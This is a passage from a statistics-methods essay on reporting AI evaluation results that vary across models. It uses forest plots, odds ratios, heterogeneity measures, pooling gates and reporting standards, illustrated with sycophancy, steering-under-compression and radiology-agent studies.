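A forest plot is the standard chart for results like these. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, explains how to read one. Each study, or here each model, has a row with a block at its estimated effect and a horizontal line for its confidence interval. The block's area shows the model's weight in the average. A diamond at the bottom marks the average, and its width shows the average's confidence interval. A vertical line marks no effect, at 0 for risk differences and 1 for odds ratios.

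These are the numbers for a forest plot of the five-model table, treating the two conditions as independent samples.

| Model | Risk difference (95% interval) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | –16.8 pp (–22.8 to –10.8) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.64) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | –4.2 pp (–10.0 to +1.6) | 0.83 (0.63 to 1.08) |
| Mistral Large 2 | +1.2 pp (–4.6 to +7.0) | 1.06 (0.81 to 1.38) |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.3 pp (–3.0 to +9.5) | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.47) |
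| Llama 4 | +18.8 pp (+13.9 to +23.7) | 3.43 (2.45 to 4.82) |
| Average of these five, equal weights | +0.5 pp (–2.1 to +3.0) | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.26) |

On the plot, Opus's line would lie entirely to the left of zero and Llama's entirely to the right, while the other three would cross zero. The diamond would sit almost on zero and be narrower than any of the five lines. Someone who looked only at the diamond would see a precise null result, but the rows above it make the opposite effects hard to miss.

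The blocks can mislead readers because large ones attract more attention. With precision weights, Llama would have the largest block on the percentage-point plot and the smallest on the odds-ratio plot. If the average gives each model equal weight, the blocks should all be the same size.

Each row should also show the model's counts, so that readers can redo the calculations. When both conditions use the same prompts, the evaluator should also report how many answers became safe and how many became unsafe. Gringras gives those two counts only for the five models together, so DeepSeek's result remains unclear.

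### Percentage points and odds ratios

Deeks and colleagues advise against pooling risk differences unless there is a clear reason to expect them to be consistent, because odds ratios and risk ratios tend to vary less between medical studies. They also call the odds ratio the hardest measure to understand, and suggest pooling on one scale and then converting the result to another. The conversion needs a starting rate, because the same odds ratio can correspond to different changes in percentage points. An odds ratio of 0.8 takes a model from 50% safe to 44%, but takes one at 95% to just under 94%.

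Nobody has shown that the medical pattern holds for AI models, and the five sycophancy effects differ from one another about equally on both scales. Percentage points are easier for a developer to use, and odds ratios allow comparisons between models that start at very different rates, so it makes sense to publish both.

Reporting both the change in rate and the odds ratio can also expose a fragile result. In the radiology study, a set of fixed rules changed the average rate of serious errors by –2.8 points (interval –6.1 to +0.5, which includes zero). The odds ratio was 0.79 (interval 0.65 to 0.96, which excludes 1). The two figures come from different calculations, so the scale may not be the only reason they disagree. But a reader who saw only the odds ratio would probably be more confident in the rules than the evidence justifies.

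### Putting the spread beside the average

An average over models should always come with τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, in the same units. For the five models, the report would give an average of +0.5 pp and a τ of about 13 pp. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging τ against a difference that would matter in practice. Gringras's 2-point equivalence margin is one such benchmark, and τ far exceeds it here.

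A prediction interval is more useful when there are many models. Brini and Leung recommend the usual formula for ten or more studies and a bootstrap version for fewer. With only five models, the interval of –46 to +47 pp is too wide to be very informative.

Seehra and colleagues describe three ways to draw a prediction interval on a forest plot: a hollow diamond, lines extending from the ends of the main diamond, and a rectangle in its own row. Readers may mistake the first two for a confidence interval, so the rectangle is probably the safest.

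The evaluator should then count how many models moved in each direction and how many of those changes were clear. For the five models, the safe rate rose in three and fell in two, but only one rise and one fall were clear. The second count is needed because noise alone could also produce three rises and two falls. The evaluator should define "clear" in advance, for example as an interval that excludes zero after a correction for the number of models.

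In the radiology study, adding a second safeguard, a language model that reviewed each entry, lowered the rate of serious errors for all six agents, by 1.0 to 7.3 points. None of the six changes was clear by itself, but the average change was –3.5 points (–6.3 to –0.7), so pooling revealed an effect that the separate results could not. Eminovic and colleagues detected no difference in the effect between agents (p = 0.43), but they were right not to call the effect consistent. They write that it "remained unclear" whether the effect differed, because it was too small to estimate reliably for each agent.

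### The same result in two abstracts

Here is a misleading summary of the five-model result:

> Across five leading language models, a map-reduce scaffold had no significant effect on sycophancy (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.91 to 1.15, p = 0.74).

Every number in it is correct. An accurate version needs about three sentences:

> Under a map-reduce scaffold, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% interval 10.8 to 22.8) and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 (13.9 to 23.7), while changes for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2 were small enough to be noise. The equal-weight average over these five models was +0.5 points (–2.1 to +3.0), but the estimated standard deviation of the true effects across models was 13 points. The average applies only to the February 2026 versions of these models on this set of multiple-choice prompts and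 does not predict the effect on another model.

The second version leaves out the p-value for the average, since few readers are interested in what it tests. If a journal allowed only one sentence, the sentence about Opus and Llama would be the best one to keep.

### Rules that decide whether to pool

Some researchers decide in advance to rely on an average only if the models agree well enough. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) preregistered such a rule, or gate. They added steering vectors to models compressed to 8 or 4 bits per weight. Steering can make a model worse at other tasks, so they measured how much accuracy each compressed model lost on math problems when they steered the sentiment of its answers, then subtracted the loss for its uncompressed version. A positive number means that steering reduced accuracy more in the compressed model.

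| Model | 8-bit (90% interval) | 4-bit (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | –1.1 pp (–3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 pp (–1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 pp (–3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 pp (–5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | –2.4 pp (–7.0 to +2.2) | –8.0 pp (–13.5 to –2.4) |
| Pooled | –1.0 pp (–2.6 to +0.7) | –1.7 pp (–6.7 to +3.3) |
| I² | 0% | 81% |
| τ | 0 pp | 4.7 pp |

The study's equivalence margin was 3 points. A pooled result could count as confirmatory only if I² was below 50% and τ was at most 5.8 points, both between models and between steered behaviors. This rule guards against declaring compression harmless based on an average over models that respond differently. The 8-bit results meet these conditions, but the 4-bit results have too high an I², although their τ of 4.7 points is within the limit. Bhandari and Wade call both pooled results descriptive, including the 8-bit one, because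 they had completed only part of the planned set of models and behaviors.

The I² threshold is the weaker part of the gate, even though the 4-bit results failed it here, because I² rises with the amount of data. With about a fifth of the data, the same τ of 4.7 points would typically give an I² of about 46%, and the 4-bit results would pass.

τ is the right quantity to limit, but 5.8 points is too generous. Bhandari and Wade took the figure from a power analysis, not from a judgment about how much disagreement would matter. If the average effect were zero and τ were 5.8 points, about 60% of models would fall outside the study's own 3-point margin, assuming a normal distribution. Keeping 95% of models inside it would require a τ of about 1.5 points. Three models are too few to estimate τ that precisely, so even a stricter limit wouldn't remove the need to look at each model.

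When a gate fails, the evaluator should publish every model's effect, the estimate of τ and any likely cause of the disagreement. The average can stay if it is clearly labelled, but the evaluator must drop the claim of equivalence. Bhandari and Wade print all the individual results and partly explain Mistral's. Compression to 4 bits had cut that model's accuracy from 54% to 35% before any steering, so it had less room to fall. A reader who didn't know this would mistake its –8.0 points for a good result.

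Researchers may also be tempted to loosen a gate when failing it would leave them with no confirmatory result. This could happen in a study like that of Bhandari and Wade, who planned to pool because a single model gave them almost no power to show equivalence. Researchers should therefore state in the preregistration what they will publish if the gate fails.

It would be better to restrict when evaluators can claim "no meaningful effect" than when they can calculate an average. Brini and Leung say the decision to pool should depend on whether the average means something, not on whether the results agree. An evaluator could then publish a useful average whatever I² is, but claim "no meaningful effect" only for models that each pass an equivalence test.

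### What existing guidance asks for

In their guidance for medical reviews, Deeks and colleagues say that reviewers must consider variation between studies, and they recommend prediction intervals as a way to present it. PRISMA 2020, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, includes items for reporting each study's result and a measure of heterogeneity for each meta-analysis.

Guidance doesn't guarantee good reporting, though. Seehra and colleagues found prediction intervals in only 23 of 121 orthodontic meta-analyses, and 17 of those 23 did not discuss what the interval meant.

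Guidance for AI evaluations contains less about effects that differ between models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Reports that follow it should give summary statistics, measures of uncertainty, the number of runs and results under alternative testing conditions. The last item would reveal some disagreements, but the summary checklist has no item on whether an effect differs between models or conditions. This omission is understandable because the standard mostly concerns reports on one model at a time.

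*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed-effects models to divide the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST's summary, a set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. Scores varied more from question to question on the task about reading tables, while the models were less consistent on any one question in the task about logical fallacies. An evaluator could add a term for how much a condition's effect varies between models, but NIST's summary doesn't mention one.

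In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide to benchmark testing, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asked readers to suggest important practices missing from the draft. A rule that reports show each model's effect next to any average would have been a good suggestion.

### Model reports

AI companies publish the results of safety tests in model reports, also called system cards. Each report usually covers one model or a small family, so an average is more likely to hide differences between languages, safeguards or scaffolds than between models from different companies. The same steps apply, with a row for each condition.

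McCaslin and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that model reports often left out basic details about methods. One problem they describe is reporting results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Reporting the results in two rows, one with safeguards and one without, would fix that.

They also mention that OpenAI's o3 report used a biology benchmark that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. They accept that such a change can improve a test, but want companies to document it well. Gringras found that changing the format moved scores on several benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points, which supports their case for documentation.

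### Practical objections

A forest plot for each important comparison can go in the main text, and the rest of the results can go in a spreadsheet. This avoids long tables, which are the most common worry about reporting results separately. Gringras's main study, for example, has 69 separate effects, counting each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, and few people would read them all. Eminovic and colleagues put the results of their individual test runs online, and Bhandari and Wade released all 105 of their result files.

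Many comparisons also produce false alarms. If none of the 69 effects were real, we would still expect three or four of the 95% intervals to exclude zero. The evaluator can allow for this by widening the intervals. A simple correction for 69 comparisons extends each interval about 3.4 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. Opus's interval then runs from about –27 to –6 pp and Llama's from about +10 to +27 pp, so both still exclude zero. The interval for DeepSeek's 6.8-point gain under ReAct no longer does. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes *evalstats*, a free Python package that widens intervals for multiple comparisons automatically.

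Wider intervals make it easier to miss a real harm, which may be the more serious mistake in safety work. An evaluator can publish both the wider and narrower intervals and rerun any model that looks worse on the narrower ones. Hiding the individual results doesn't solve false alarms, because the evaluator has still seen them and can choose which to mention.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. A company may not want to publish results for an unreleased model, and a customer may have agreed only to private testing. The evaluator can replace the model names with letters, and readers would still see whether the effects point in opposite directions. If even that reveals too much, the evaluator can report τ, how many models clearly improved, and how many clearly got worse.

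Neither option helps someone who needs to know whether their own model is the one that got worse. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, any details that could help people misuse a model, and printing a statement from that body in the public report. The same arrangement could work for commercial secrets. In its statement, the body would need to say whether any model got clearly worse, and the evaluator would have to tell the companies that use that model.
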